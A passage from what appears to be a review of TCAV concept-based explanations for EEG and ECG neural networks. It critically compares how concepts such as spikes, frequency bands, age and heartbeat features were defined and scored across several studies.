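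Eye movements had a negative influence on "left fist", but the team warns that this does not make them evidence for "right fist". In any one window the two probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one raises the other. But the score covers only left-fist windows. In right-fist windows, eye movements might lower the probability of "right fist", which would mean they make both movements harder to recognise.

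### What the scores showed

| Class | Concept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure | Periodic discharges, lateralised and generalised | Positive in nearly all layers |
| Seizure | Spikes | Positive in the encoder only |
| Seizure | Background | Negative in the encoder only |
| Seizure | Technical artefacts | Not significant, but close in the last two layers |
| Left fist | Alpha, right somatosensory and motor cortex | Positive in all five layers |
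| Left fist | Alpha, left somatosensory and motor cortex | Negative or not significant |
| Left fist | Alpha, premotor cortex, both sides | Negative in the encoder and summariser |
| Left fist | Alpha, primary visual cortex, both sides | Not significant in any layer |

The results for periodic discharges are the most convincing of the seizure findings. Neurologists associate these discharges with seizures, and background windows from the same corpus serve as a partial control. If the network had only responded to a peculiarity of that corpus, the background windows should have scored positive too, but they did not. There could still be a confound, because patients with periodic discharges are often seriously ill and their EEGs may be abnormal in other ways.

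For spikes, the team suggests that the encoder keeps what is relevant to seizures and filters out noise. This explanation fits background better than spikes, which are hardly noise to a seizure detector. Another possible explanation is the averaging within each one-minute window. The window becomes 160 lists of numbers, which the summariser averages in four groups of 40. A one-second spike affects only about three of those lists, so averaging would dilute it heavily. But averaging can't fully explain the result, because the spike concept had already lost significance at the encoding augment, one step earlier.

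The change between layers is also hard to interpret. Nicolson and colleagues prove that CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the step between the layers is linear, apart from a possible periodic part. They suspect that CAVs in different layers capture different components of a concept. The spike CAVs in the encoder and the summariser may therefore represent two versions of "spike". Madsen and colleagues do not report separability, so readers cannot tell whether the later layers no longer encode spikes or still encode them but do not use them. A significant result in one layer and a non-significant result in another also do not establish that the two layers differ.

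In the fist network, the motor cortex showed the left-right difference that physiology predicts, since the right hemisphere controls the left hand. The primary visual cortex showed no effect, which makes a general artefact of the method less likely. The team's explanations of the other regional results are more speculative. The team suggests that the premotor cortex scored differently because it mainly plans movements, while the windows show people performing them. Two other visual areas were significant in the last layer, perhaps because a visual cue started each movement, but the team says this needs further experiments.

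The sign of the motor result is a bigger problem. *Modulation of event-related desynchronization in robot-assisted hand performance* reports that alpha power over the right motor cortex falls during imagined movement of the left hand. A network that had learned this should raise its output for "left fist" when alpha power on the right falls. However, the formula for the concept takes the absolute deviation, so it does not distinguish a decrease from an increase.

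Suppose alpha power in the right motor cortex averages 10 units in a session, with a standard deviation of 3. Windows with 16 units and 4 units are both two standard deviations from the mean, so both can become examples of "alpha activity in the right motor cortex", even though the rhythm is strong in the first and weak in the second. If the examples contained equal numbers of each, the rises and falls would cancel in the mean, and a CAV calculated as the difference of two means would point to whatever else those windows had in common instead of alpha power.

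Equal numbers of rises and falls are unlikely. Power cannot drop below zero, so a fall in this example can reach at most 3.3 standard deviations, while a rise has no upper limit. Picking the largest deviation therefore probably favours rises. If so, the positive score would mean that more alpha on the right pushes the network towards "left fist", the reverse of the expected effect. The timing of the rhythm could explain this. In *EEG measures of sensorimotor processing and their development are abnormal in children*, alpha power on the side opposite the moving hand fell to its lowest at about 0.7 seconds, then rose to a peak at about 2 seconds. A 4-second window could include both phases, and the network might use either. Madsen and colleagues do not report how many of their examples were rises. Their result supports the claim that the network treats the two hemispheres differently, but does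 not show which change in alpha it responds to.

### Complementary and competing definitions

Two definitions compete when both are supposed to capture the same concept for the same network. If their scores differ by more than sampling noise, either at least one set of examples shows something besides the concept, or the two sets show different varieties of it. Complementary definitions cover different concepts, so their scores can differ without contradiction. For example, a network can respond strongly to periodic discharges and weakly to alpha activity in the motor cortex.

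The two strategies in this study are almost entirely complementary. The study used epileptic events to explain the seizure network and brain regions to explain the fist network, with windows of different lengths. The directions of the CAVs are not comparable either, because the team trained the two networks separately. The study therefore shows that usable EEG concepts can be built from labels and from source localisation, but it does not show that the two methods are interchangeable.

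The closest thing to a comparison is in the fist network, where labelled left-fist recordings and alpha activity in the right motor cortex both had positive scores. This match is reassuring because the two are physiologically linked, but they are still different concepts. Moving a fist also changes other rhythms and may produce muscle artefacts, so a network could respond to left-fist recordings by relying on those signals and ignoring alpha.

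The study's variants of the deviation formula were competing definitions. Each would have produced its own examples of "alpha activity in the right motor cortex" from the same 70 hours of EEG, but Madsen and colleagues report TCAV scores for only one. They could have scored the others without new recordings or retraining, and a version that kept the sign of the deviation would also have separated rises from falls.

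## Abnormal EEG detection: labelled events, isolated rhythms and patient metadata

Brenner and colleagues reported scores for several definitions of the same concept, whereas Madsen and colleagues had competing definitions but reported scores for only one. Brenner and colleagues defined theta rhythm in two ways, by filtering patients' EEGs and by generating artificial waves, and took spikes from two sources, a public collection and recordings at their own hospital. They ran all the examples through the same trained network and concluded that the scores were "consistent across the applied concept generation strategies". Mincu and colleagues had made a similar statement about their three ways of using the time window, but only for artificial data and without figures. Brenner and colleagues plot their scores by concept and layer, so readers can examine the claim.

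### The network and its task

The network classifies EEGs as normal or abnormal. It was trained on the abnormal EEG corpus of Temple University Hospital, which holds 2,993 recordings labelled by trained specialists, with 276 reserved for testing. The "abnormal" category is broad. *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology* (Gemein, Schirrmeister and colleagues, 2020) lists epilepsy, stroke, depression and Alzheimer's disease among the diagnoses, and the patients' ages range from 7 days to 96 years.

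Brenner and colleagues chose XceptionTime, an architecture that other researchers designed to recognise hand gestures from muscle signals. Its modules scan the recording with filters 11, 21 and 41 samples long, or 0.07 to 0.27 seconds. A pooling step then averages the result into a fixed 50 positions, so the network accepts recordings of any length. A few small layers turn those positions into a classification. The team computed CAVs only in the last four layers.

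The network was 85.1 per cent accurate on the test recordings. Gemein and colleagues reached 81 to 86 per cent on the same corpus, with both deep networks and hand-crafted features. They argue that the accuracy of such classifiers may level off near 90 per cent, because two neurologists in older studies agreed on normal versus abnormal in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The network is therefore about as accurate as these other classifiers, and its explanations are more useful than those of a seizure detector that is wrong on a quarter of its inputs.

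The team used only the first minute of each test recording, to stay comparable with some earlier work. Schirrmeister, Gemein and colleagues (2017), in *Deep learning with convolutional neural networks for decoding and visualization of EEG pathology*, had discarded that minute because of its stronger artefacts. Gemein and colleagues also discarded it, and suggested that staff might still have been adjusting the electrode cap or patients finding a comfortable position. The TCAV scores therefore reflect how the network responds to what is probably the noisiest minute of each abnormal recording.

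### Where the examples came from

The event concepts come from the public event corpus that Madsen and colleagues also used. It has six labels: spikes, generalised periodic discharges, lateralised periodic discharges, eye movements, artefacts and background. Brenner and colleagues joined annotations across all channels when they followed one another without a gap, and cut out each resulting block at its own length. Their pools ranged from 80 spikes to 718 lateralised periodic discharges.

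For a second set of event concepts, an experienced epileptologist marked the same kinds of event in video EEGs from 45 patients at the university hospital in Aachen. The hospital's epilepsy monitoring unit rarely records periodic discharges, so this set covers only spikes (again 80 examples), eye movements, artefacts and background.

The rhythm concepts are five frequency bands: delta (1 to 3 cycles per second), theta (4 to 7), alpha (8 to 13), beta (14 to 30) and gamma (above 30). In one version, the team took real EEGs from the hospital's general collection and filtered out everything outside the band. In the other, they simulated each example by picking one frequency within the band and generating a sine wave at that frequency for every channel, with a random starting phase. They then rescaled each channel, stretched it unevenly in height and in time, and added noise.

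Filtered theta still rises and falls in strength as the patient's own theta did, and is stronger over some parts of the head than others. A simulated wave varies only in the ways the programmer specified, and has no traces of a patient's drowsiness, medication or illness.

The last set of concepts is defined by age and sex, which the team read from the file headers, so it needs no signal processing or event labels. They formed groups of 100 men, 100 women, 100 people aged 60 or over and 79 people aged 30 or under.

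The standard analysis compared all these concepts with the same set of examples, the first minutes of 184 randomly chosen EEGs. For each run, the team drew 75 concept examples and 75 comparison examples, trained a linear classifier on two thirds of them and kept the rest to measure separability. They computed a TCAV score for the class "abnormal" in each of the four layers, repeated the procedure 100 times and averaged the scores. They then used a t-test to check whether the concept scored higher than its control.

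The layers are large for so few examples. The earliest of the four has 384 × 50 = 19,200 activations, while each classifier learns from about 100 recordings. With that many dimensions, a linear boundary can perfectly separate almost any two groups of that size, so only the accuracy on the held-out third is informative.

### Scores by concept and layer

| Concept | Source of the examples | Compared with random EEGs | Compared with the other concepts |
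|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes | Public labels | Significant in all four layers | Significant in all four layers |
| Periodic discharges, both types | Public labels | Significant in all four layers | Significant in all four layers |
| Eye movements, artefacts, background | Public labels | A few high scores, in late layers only | Eye movements and artefacts in one layer |
| Spikes | Aachen labels | High throughout | Similar |
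| Eye movements | Aachen labels | Low overall | Relevant in three layers |
| Theta | Filtered and simulated | Significant, and highest of all when simulated | Significant in all four layers |
| Delta | Filtered and simulated | Significant | Not significant |
| Alpha, beta, gamma | Filtered and simulated | Not significant | High in some layers |
| Men, women | File headers | Not significant | Not tested |
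| Aged 60 or over | File headers | Significant in the earlier layers | Not tested |
| Aged 30 or under | File headers | High in the last layer | Not tested |

The epileptic patterns and the slow rhythms both scored as a neurologist would hope. Melles, Oymann and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Guidelines for NEDC's EEG Corpora*, explain that the slow rhythms, delta and theta, are normal in sleep and drowsiness, but a lot of either in a fully awake adult suggests something is wrong with the brain.

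The high scores for eye movements, artefacts and background are less welcome, since none of these is a sign of disease. They turn up late in the network, where a score has a narrower meaning. At most an averaging step separates the last layer from the output, so the gradient g there is the same for every recording. By the result of Aslam and colleagues, each run at that layer gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. With the simplest recipe for a CAV, and leaving aside its length, the sensitivity becomes

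g · [μ(concept) − μ(comparison)] = mean output for concept examples − mean output for comparison examples

A score of 1 then means only that the network rates the concept examples, on average, as more abnormal than the random EEGs. Running the network on both sets would show this without a CAV.

A high score for background may reflect how the snippets were chosen. The *TUH EEG Event Corpus* draws on sessions known to contain epileptic discharges, artefacts or eye movements, so some of its background snippets come from patients whose EEGs are abnormal elsewhere. The network may rate these snippets as slightly more abnormal than the average hospital EEG. Brenner and colleagues offer two other explanations. The snippets can overlap with other events, and the classifiers separated these three concepts from random EEGs less well than the epileptic ones, which makes the CAVs noisy. *Improved EEG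 Event Classification Using Differential Energy* (2018), which introduced the corpus, reports that 99 per cent of the data is background. Poor separation is therefore almost inevitable for background, because comparing it with random EEGs is close to comparing two random samples.

The low scores for artefacts in the earlier layers may also be misleading. Brenner and colleagues read them as a sign that the network had not mistakenly learned to use artefacts. But their comparison examples were the first minutes of recordings, where artefacts are most common. If the comparison set contains many artefacts, its mean activation lies close to that of the artefact concept, leaving little difference for the CAV to capture. Consistent with this, eye movements in the Aachen data scored low against random first minutes but became relevant in three of the four layers once the team compared them with the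 other labelled events.

The t-test, as the team describes it, checks only whether a concept scores higher than its control. A concept that pushes the network towards "normal" would score near 0, and the test would not distinguish it from a concept with no effect. Alpha rhythm is a plausible example, because it dominates the EEG of a relaxed, awake adult with closed eyes. If filtered alpha had scored 0.1 and simulated alpha 0.5, both would count as "not significant", and the two strategies would appear to agree.

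### Age and sex

Random EEGs are an inefficient comparison for sex. Write M and F for the mean activations of men and women. If half the random patients are men, the comparison mean is (M + F)/2, and the simplest recipe gives

CAV for men = M − (M + F)/2 = (M − F)/2

CAV for women = F − (M + F)/2 = (F − M)/2

The two CAVs point in opposite directions, and each contains only half the difference between the sexes, with no less sampling noise. Comparing men directly with women would double the signal. Brenner and colleagues skipped this comparison for the header concepts because their classifiers performed close to chance. The result therefore shows only that the team could not find a stable direction for sex in these layers, not that the network ignores sex. Mincu and colleagues had the same result for sex in intensive-care records.

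The scores for age are harder to interpret. Older age raised the output for "abnormal" in the earlier layers, while younger age raised it in the last layer. The team notes that older people are slightly over-represented in the training data, which the network may have picked up. They also warn that the age classifiers were so inaccurate that the network may not have stably encoded age at all. They recommend that future studies test whether a concept is encoded, for example by shuffling the labels, before interpreting its score.

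Even a solid age effect would not necessarily be a fault, because clinicians judge an EEG partly by what is normal at the patient's age. Schirrmeister and colleagues searched the written reports on the recordings and found the word "age" 9.7 times as often in reports on recordings that their networks had misclassified as in reports on correctly classified ones. The clinicians had taken age into account, while the networks had only the signal. It would be sensible for a network to infer age from the signal and adjust for it. A header concept cannot distinguish this adjustment from a shortcut such as "old, therefore abnormal".

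### Comparing the rhythms with one another

Relative TCAV compared each rhythm with the other four instead of with random EEGs. Theta remained significant in all four layers, delta was no longer significant, and alpha, beta and gamma gained high scores in some layers. Changing the comparison examples therefore altered the results for four of the five bands, whereas switching from filtered to simulated examples had not changed the significance of any band.

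Some of this follows from arithmetic. With the simplest recipe and equal shares of the other four bands, the relative CAV for a band is proportional to

μ(band) − average of all five band means

Anything the five isolated rhythms have in common cancels out, including the removal of most of each example's spectrum. The five CAVs also add up to zero before they are scaled to length 1, so the five sensitivities cannot all be positive for any recording. To have a positive sensitivity, a band now has to raise the output more than the average band does.

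Suppose that, measured against random EEGs, theta has a sensitivity of 6 in every recording, delta 1, and beta and gamma 0. Alpha has a sensitivity of 3 in 60 per cent of recordings and −3 in the rest. The standard TCAV scores are 1 for theta, 1 for delta and 0.6 for alpha. In the first group of recordings, the average over the five bands is 2, so delta is below average and alpha is above it. In the second group, the average is 0.8, so delta is above average and alpha is below it. The relative scores are therefore 1 for theta, 0.4 for delta and 0.6 for alpha. Delta's score falls from 1 to 0.4, below alpha's, although the network and the recordings are the same.

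The loss of delta is therefore not evidence that the network ignores it, and may only mean that theta matters more. The new scores for alpha, beta and gamma are a bigger problem, because anyone who saw only the relative analysis might conclude that the network treats fast rhythms as signs of disease. Brenner and colleagues report this difference, but their conclusion about consistency is based on the standard analysis.

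Relative TCAV strengthens the evidence for the labelled events, because it compares each type of event with others cut from the same recordings by the same procedure. Likely confounds, such as differences between the event corpus and the general collection or between first minutes and later ones, can therefore no longer explain much of the scores. Spikes and both types of periodic discharge stayed significant in all four layers, which is the most persuasive result in the study.

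### How far the definitions agreed

Brenner and colleagues judged consistency by looking at the patterns of scores. Filtered and simulated bands led to "a similar distribution of TCAV scores", and so did the two sets of labelled events. The team reports no agreement statistic, such as a correlation or an average difference between paired scores. It also doesn't report the cosine between the filtered and simulated theta CAVs, or how often the two give the same recording sensitivities of the same sign. Two CAVs with equal scores can give sensitivities of opposite sign for half the recordings, so the evidence only shows agreement on which concepts reach significance and roughly how high they score. Whether the CAVs' directions and their sensitivities for individual recordings also agree is unknown, but others could check using the team's published code and trained model.

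The claim is also narrower than its wording suggests. The team counts labelled excerpts, synthetic data and metadata as three strategies, but defined no concept by more than one of them. For instance, it did not simulate spikes to compare with the labelled ones, or have an expert label theta rhythms. Experts labelled both event sets, at two hospitals, so comparing the sets is a useful test of whether the result carries over to a new source, but not of whether it holds under a different strategy. Only the five frequency bands have two competing definitions, filtering and simulation.

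Both strategies singled out theta and delta from the five bands. If each had independently picked two bands at random, they would have matched one time in ten. The match is weaker evidence than this figure suggests, because the picks were not independent. Both sets of CAVs come from the same network, whose quirks affect them equally, and both use the same random EEGs, which by itself makes the CAVs more alike.

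The pool of spikes has only 80 excerpts, and each run draws 75 of them, so any two draws share at least 70. The classifier trains on only 50 of the 75, so two training sets overlap less, by about 31 excerpts on average if the split is random. Still, all 100 runs draw from the same 80 excerpts, which come from at most 36 recordings. The spread across runs therefore shows how much the score varies within this small pool, but not how much it would change with spikes from other patients. Spikes were also scarce in *Nested Deep Learning Model Towards a Foundation Model for Brain Signal Data*, where Wei, Mo and colleagues (2024) cut 12,675 two-second segments from the event corpus and only 185 contained a spike.

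The significance threshold was also lenient. The team used the Bonferroni correction with m = 2, so a p-value had to be below 0.025. The public event labels alone give 6 concepts × 4 layers = 24 tests, for which the corrected threshold would be about 0.002. The five sets of concepts together give 96 tests, so a threshold of 0.025 would produce 2.4 false positives on average if no concept had any effect. Isolated results, like the peak for young patients in the last layer, are the most likely to be false positives. A concept that is significant in all four layers is much less likely to be one, though results from neighbouring layers of the same network are not independent.

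The Aachen recordings, however, are good evidence that the spike concept is robust. They come from different patients, different equipment and a different annotator, and they supply 80 new spikes, which the redraws could not. The spike concept scored high again. Eye movements, artefacts and background from Aachen did not score as high. They should have if the classifier had only learned to tell Aachen recordings from the random EEGs, which all came from Philadelphia.

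A similar argument supports the rhythm result. The network was trained only on complete EEGs, so every isolated rhythm differs from its training data. If this mismatch had produced the scores, all five bands should have scored alike, but only theta and delta were significant. An artefact would have to grow stronger at low frequencies to produce this pattern.

Filtering does create one such artefact. Most of the power in a real EEG lies at low frequencies, so a recording filtered to delta keeps a large amplitude, while one filtered to gamma is nearly flat. A network could respond to this difference in amplitude instead of the rhythm. The simulated waves do not have this imbalance, because the team generated every band from sine waves and rescaled them. They also did not come from patients, so drowsiness or medication cannot explain their scores. The two definitions have different weaknesses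 but led to the same two bands, which makes their agreement more convincing than the one-in-ten calculation alone suggests. The evidence would be stronger still if an untrained network, or one trained on shuffled labels, did not produce the same agreement.

### Brief events and one-minute windows

Brenner and colleagues criticise the earlier EEG study for using fixed 60-second windows, arguing that events are often short and that a long window may cover several different labels. Wei and colleagues put the length of a spike at 100 to 250 milliseconds, less than 0.5% of a 60-second window.

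The results of the two studies fit this criticism and are what we would expect if long windows dilute short events. Periodic discharges, which can fill a whole minute, were significant in nearly all layers for Madsen and colleagues and in all four for Brenner and colleagues. Spikes were significant only in the encoder when windows were one minute long, but in every tested layer when excerpts were cut to length.

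However, the studies differ in much besides the window, so comparing them cannot show that the window caused the difference. One network detects seizures and the other detects general abnormality. The architectures have little in common, the statistical tests differ, and Madsen and colleagues corrected much more strictly for multiple testing. An experiment with XceptionTime could settle the matter, since it accepts inputs of any length. One would cut out the same 80 spikes with 1, 10 and 60 seconds around them and compute the scores in the same layers.

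Cutting the events to length also creates a problem that Brenner and colleagues do not discuss. Their random EEGs last a minute, so each of the 50 positions after pooling averages 180 samples, or 1.2 seconds. In a one-second event, each position averages three samples, or 0.02 seconds, so the activations fluctuate more from one position to the next. The network also pads the ends of every input with artificial values, which affect a much larger share of a short excerpt. A linear classifier could use these differences, and the resulting CAV would point partly towards "short recording". The control events were also excerpts and scored low in the earlier layers, which gives some reassurance, but only if they were about as short as the spikes. The team does not report their lengths. Trimming the random EEGs to the same lengths as the events would remove this doubt.

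Trimming an excerpt too closely may also remove the contrast that makes the event a spike to a neurologist. Wei and colleagues kept half a second of signal on each side of the annotated second because a spike, by definition, has to stand out from its surroundings. A one-second excerpt, a two-second segment and a one-minute window are therefore three definitions of "spike", and each could yield a different CAV from the same annotations.

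Melles and colleagues, who maintain the Temple University collections, now call the event corpus "somewhat obsolete". Their current annotation guidelines follow the 2021 standard terminology and use new names for periodic discharges. Repeating the analysis with up-to-date labels would also change the concept definitions, if only slightly.

### Evidence from other networks

Researchers using other methods also found that slow rhythms matter in this task. Schirrmeister and colleagues changed the strength of individual frequencies in the input and measured how the outputs of two networks changed. Both networks relied strongly on delta and theta, the bands in which abnormal recordings had more power than normal ones. Gemein and colleagues found that models with hand-made features and deep networks both used delta and theta power, especially at electrodes over the temples. Brenner and colleagues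 had also found theta important in an earlier network that used frequency features.

These findings make it likely that XceptionTime uses slow rhythms too, so the high scores for theta and delta are probably right. The scores are weaker evidence of robustness, because if a network responds strongly to theta, two rough definitions of theta can both score high even when their CAVs point in quite different directions. A rhythm with a weak or disputed influence would be a harder test of robustness than such an obvious concept.

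The closest thing to a follow-up is the 2026 study by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues, who examined three newer networks trained to detect abnormal EEGs. They used recordings of 3,036 people, about 30 per cent of them abnormal, and took the concepts of abnormality, age group, sex and medication from metadata. The study is not a replication, because they defined each concept in only one way, included no events or frequency bands among the concepts, and changed the score. Their score is the share of concept examples that a linear classifier places on the concept's side. It measures whether a layer encodes the concept and does not involve the gradient of the output for "abnormal".

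All three networks they tested encoded sex only weakly, which matches the results of Brenner and colleagues. For age, they also replaced the internal features most closely aligned with a concept by their average values in a target group, and checked whether this erased the concept while leaving another intact. They could erase age and largely spare abnormality in two layers of one network, SleepFM, but both deteriorated together in an early layer of another, LaBraM. In a layer like LaBraM's, a CAV for "older patient" would be hard to tell from one for "abnormal", so a high score for age would mean little. This could also have happened in the earlier layers of XceptionTime, where the older patients scored high.

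In the same study, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues also worked in reverse, from the label "abnormal" to the slow rhythms. They took an abnormal adult EEG, shifted its features in SleepFM towards the average for normal recordings, and translated the result back into a frequency spectrum. The excess delta and theta power fell and the missing alpha peak returned, even though they had defined the direction of the shift only by the label, without any information about rhythms. The return of alpha supports the suspicion that alpha counts towards "normal" in such networks. Testing only for high scores would miss this.

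A concept can also be defined in words. *EEG-CLIP* describes a network trained on the abnormal EEG corpus to match EEGs with text descriptions. For the phrase "Excessive beta activity", the gradients were largest between 14 and 30 Hz. For a phrase about 20 Hz beta spindles in central regions, they peaked near 20 Hz and at the central electrodes. A written phrase could therefore be a third way to define a rhythm, alongside filtering and simulation. But it would need a network trained on text, so its CAV could not be compared directly with those from XceptionTime.

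All the scores from Brenner and colleagues come from a single trained XceptionTime network. They did not retrain it from another random seed, so filtered and simulated theta may agree in this network but disagree in another. *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* (2026) notes the same gap in earlier TCAV research on EEG, and its own ECG experiments use five separately trained models.

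## ECG models: concepts from diagnoses and from heartbeat annotations

Two teams trained the same ECG architecture several times and repeated the TCAV analysis on each trained network, so their results show how much a score depends on the particular network. Concepts are easy to define for the ECG because large collections store a diagnosis with each recording, software measures the height and width of every wave, and some databases label each heartbeat.

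### Cardiologists' rules as concepts

In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) named three concepts after heart diseases. To define them, they applied cardiologists' rules for recognising each disease to wave measurements from an ECG analysis program, rather than using diagnostic labels.

- **Complete left bundle branch block**, in which the left ventricle activates late: the QRS complex lasts at least 120 milliseconds.
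- **Left ventricular hypertrophy**, an increase in the muscle mass of the left ventricle: the Sokolow-Lyon index exceeds 3.5 millivolts. The index adds the R wave (the upward peak of the QRS complex) in lead V5 to the S wave (the dip after it) in lead V1.
- **Earlier heart attack**: the ECG meets at least one of three criteria, mainly about the Q wave, the small dip at the start of the QRS complex.

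Age over 75 and female sex were two further concepts. The networks were trained to assign 23 diagnostic labels to ECGs from PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 recordings. The two architectures were LeNet, which has only three convolutional layers, and XResNet, which is much deeper but hardly more accurate, with an average AUROC of 0.929 against LeNet's 0.925.

The team trained each architecture ten times from different random starts. For each trained network, they computed ten CAVs, drawing new comparison examples each time, which gave 100 scores for each combination of layer, concept and diagnosis. They interpreted a result only if the linear classifier separated the concept from the comparison examples with more than 70 per cent accuracy, and if the middle half of the 100 scores spanned less than 0.25 and excluded 0.5.

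The three disease rules passed in nearly every layer of both architectures, and each raised the output for its own disease. Wide QRS complexes and abnormal Q waves also lowered the output for "normal". A high Sokolow-Lyon index did not do so consistently, which makes sense because many healthy people have one. The results for age and sex were less regular. Female sex raised the output for "normal" in both architectures but strongly lowered the output for one type of heart attack only in LeNet.

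The check on the middle half of the scores can pass a concept that has the opposite effect in two of the ten networks. Suppose a concept scores 0.95 in eight networks and 0.05 in the other two. The 20 low scores all fall in the bottom quarter, which the check excludes, so the concept passes. If it also scored 0.05 in a third network, it would fail. The average score helps detect such cases, since it would be only 0.77 in this example. An average close to 1 therefore rules out a reversal of this kind.

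Wagner and colleagues list five competing rules for hypertrophy and four for heart attacks. Among the hypertrophy rules, the Lewis index uses leads I and III instead of V1 and V5, and another rule requires only a very deep S wave in V1 or V2. They measured how well each rule matched the diagnostic label and ran TCAV only on the best match. This was a sensible way to pick one concept per disease, but it favoured high TCAV scores because the networks had learned to predict those same labels.

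The other rules might well have scored lower. The team's attribution maps for hypertrophy put most weight on the R waves in V5, V1 and V6, and the only sign that S waves mattered was some weight in V1. A rule based on S waves alone would therefore be a good test of whether "hypertrophy" scores as high under another definition. All the measurements are public, so the comparison would need no new recordings.

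### Diagnostic labels as concepts

In *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025) started from diagnostic labels. Their network, a commercial product from South Korea, is designed to detect a weak left ventricle, a key sign of heart failure. They tested it on 681 patients, 98 of whom had the condition according to ultrasound. Its AUROC was 0.971, or 0.919 when they reduced its output to "high risk" or "low risk".

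The concepts came from a different dataset, the PhysioNet Challenge 2021 recordings. The team used its labels to form nine concepts: atrial fibrillation or flutter, left and right bundle branch block, left and right axis deviation, prolonged QT interval, conduction disorder, abnormal Q wave and abnormal T wave. The comparison examples for each concept were random ECGs without that feature. In the first of the network's four blocks, left bundle branch block scored 0.984, atrial fibrillation 0.974 and abnormal T wave 0.964.

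Lee and colleagues obtained a narrow 95 per cent confidence interval for left bundle branch block, from 0.978 to 0.990, by repeating the test on one fixed network with one set of labels. They did not retrain the network or define any of the nine concepts in a second way, so the interval leaves out the variation that either change would cause. Retraining matters less for a finished product, since hospitals run exactly that network, but the scores may not carry over to its next version.

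All nine concepts are findings that cardiologists already associate with heart failure, so the team expected all of them to score high. It would have been useful to also test an ECG abnormality with no known link to heart failure. If that had scored 0.9 too, the CAVs might all represent "abnormal ECG" in general. Some of the concepts also overlap, since bundle branch blocks are conduction disorders.

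Labels are also confounded, since people with left bundle branch block are often older and often have other heart disease. Wagner and colleagues' rule selects on the width of the QRS complex, so it also includes right bundle branch block, which widens the complex too. Both versions of "left bundle branch block" scored high, but for different outputs of different networks, so the high scores are not evidence that the two versions are interchangeable.

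The problem is most obvious when the label is also what the network predicts. Jang and Jo tested the concept "atrial fibrillation" on a network that detects atrial fibrillation. The concept scored well above 0.5 in every layer, while abnormal T waves and a slow heartbeat stayed close to 0.5. Like the kidney-injury concept in the intensive-care study, this test is a sanity check, and a cardiologist learns little from it.

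### Three concepts from beat and rhythm annotations

In atrial fibrillation the atria quiver instead of contracting, so the P wave disappears and the heart beats irregularly. A more informative analysis would test whether the network responds to features such as the irregular timing, not just to fibrillation as a whole. Jennah and colleagues at Hassan First University in Morocco aimed to do this in *Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations*.

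They cut 84 ECG recordings, each about a day long, into 10-second windows and trained AFNet, a compact convolutional network, to classify each window as fibrillation or not. AFNet reached an AUROC of 0.976 on patients who were not in its training data. They also calculated three concepts from the recordings' annotations, which mark every beat and every change of rhythm.

- **Irregular timing** is the variability of the intervals between successive heartbeats.
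- **Ectopic beats** is the proportion of abnormal beats in the window.
- **Distance to rhythm change** is how far the window lies, in time, from a switch between one rhythm and another.

The first two concepts are visible in the window, but the third mostly is not, because ten seconds of ECG rarely show whether the rhythm will change an hour later. If a linear classifier can find this concept at all, it probably relies on something correlated with it, such as features of patients whose rhythm changes often. The concept's sign is also hard to interpret, because the paper describes it as "proximity" in the methods and "distance" in the tables, and swapping the two would turn every positive result into a negative one.

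The team recorded activations after the second, third and fourth of AFNet's four main blocks, which they call early, middle and final. They repeated the following procedure 200 times. They sampled up to 300 windows with the concept and 300 without it, trained a logistic regression on them and computed the TCAV score for fibrillation. Each time, they also trained a second classifier on windows with random labels. They then compared the 200 real scores with the 200 random ones in a permutation test, correcting for the nine combinations of concept and depth. Below, "positive" means that moving towards the concept raises the output for fibrillation more often than moving in a random direction does.

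Eight of the nine combinations were significant at first. However, the test becomes more sensitive as the analyst adds redraws, so a significant difference may still be small. If scores vary between redraws with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two averages of 200 has a standard error of 0.01. A gap of 0.03 would be clearly significant, although it might not matter clinically. The 200 redraws also come from the same 84 patients at most, so they cannot show whether the result would hold for other patients.

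The AFNet study does not report separability either, so readers cannot filter its concepts as Wagner and colleagues would have, by discarding any that the classifier recognised less than 70 per cent of the time. Such a filter would matter most for the concept "distance to rhythm change".

### Removing the predicted label from the concept

Fibrillation makes the heartbeat irregular, so windows with irregular timing are mostly fibrillation windows. A classifier that should learn "irregular" could learn "fibrillation" instead, and the score would be as circular as the one from Jang and Jo. With the simplest recipe for a CAV, the difference of two means, the size of the problem depends on two proportions:

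CAV = c + (p − q) · a

Here p is the share of fibrillation windows among the concept examples and q is their share among the comparison examples. The vector a is the average difference in activations between fibrillation and other rhythms, and c is the difference that irregular timing makes within a rhythm (assumed to be the same in fibrillation and other rhythms). If 80 per cent of the irregular windows and 20 per cent of the regular ones show fibrillation, the CAV is c + 0.6a. When a is large relative to c, the CAV mostly points towards fibrillation.

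Jennah and colleagues removed this term by rebuilding every CAV from windows without fibrillation, which makes p and q both zero. They left the network and the method unchanged, so this directly tests the effect of changing a concept's definition. The next table gives the results for the original network.

| Concept | Depth | All windows | Windows without fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular timing | Early | Positive | Positive |
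| Irregular timing | Middle | Negative | Negative |
| Irregular timing | Final | Negative | Positive |
| Ectopic beats | Early | Positive | Positive |
| Ectopic beats | Middle | Negative | Negative |
| Ectopic beats | Final | Not significant | Positive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Early | Positive | Positive |
| Distance to rhythm change | Middle | Positive | Not significant |
| Distance to rhythm change | Final | Negative | Negative |

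Six of the nine results kept their direction and stayed significant. One reversed direction, one lost significance and one became significant. The result that lost significance also changed sign, since it is negative in a later table in the paper.

The reversal for irregular timing is the most instructive because the original result was the unexpected one. Only an averaging step and the classification head follow the final block. If the head is a single linear layer, the difference-of-means CAV compares average outputs, as in the last layer of the EEG network. An accurate fibrillation detector gives irregular windows a higher output than regular ones, so in that case the score should have been positive, but it was significantly negative.

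Logistic regression can produce such a result because the direction it finds can differ from the difference of means. Suppose irregular windows raise one activation by 1 and another by 0.5 on average, and within each class the two activations have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If the activations are normally distributed, the best linear classifier weights them in the ratio 0.55 to −0.4, because subtracting the second cancels noise that the two share. If the output for fibrillation has the gradient (0.2, 1) with respect to these activations, the difference of means gives a sensitivity of 0.7 and the classifier's direction gives −0.29. The apparent negative effect of irregular timing may therefore have come from the classifier and not from anything medically strange in AFNet.

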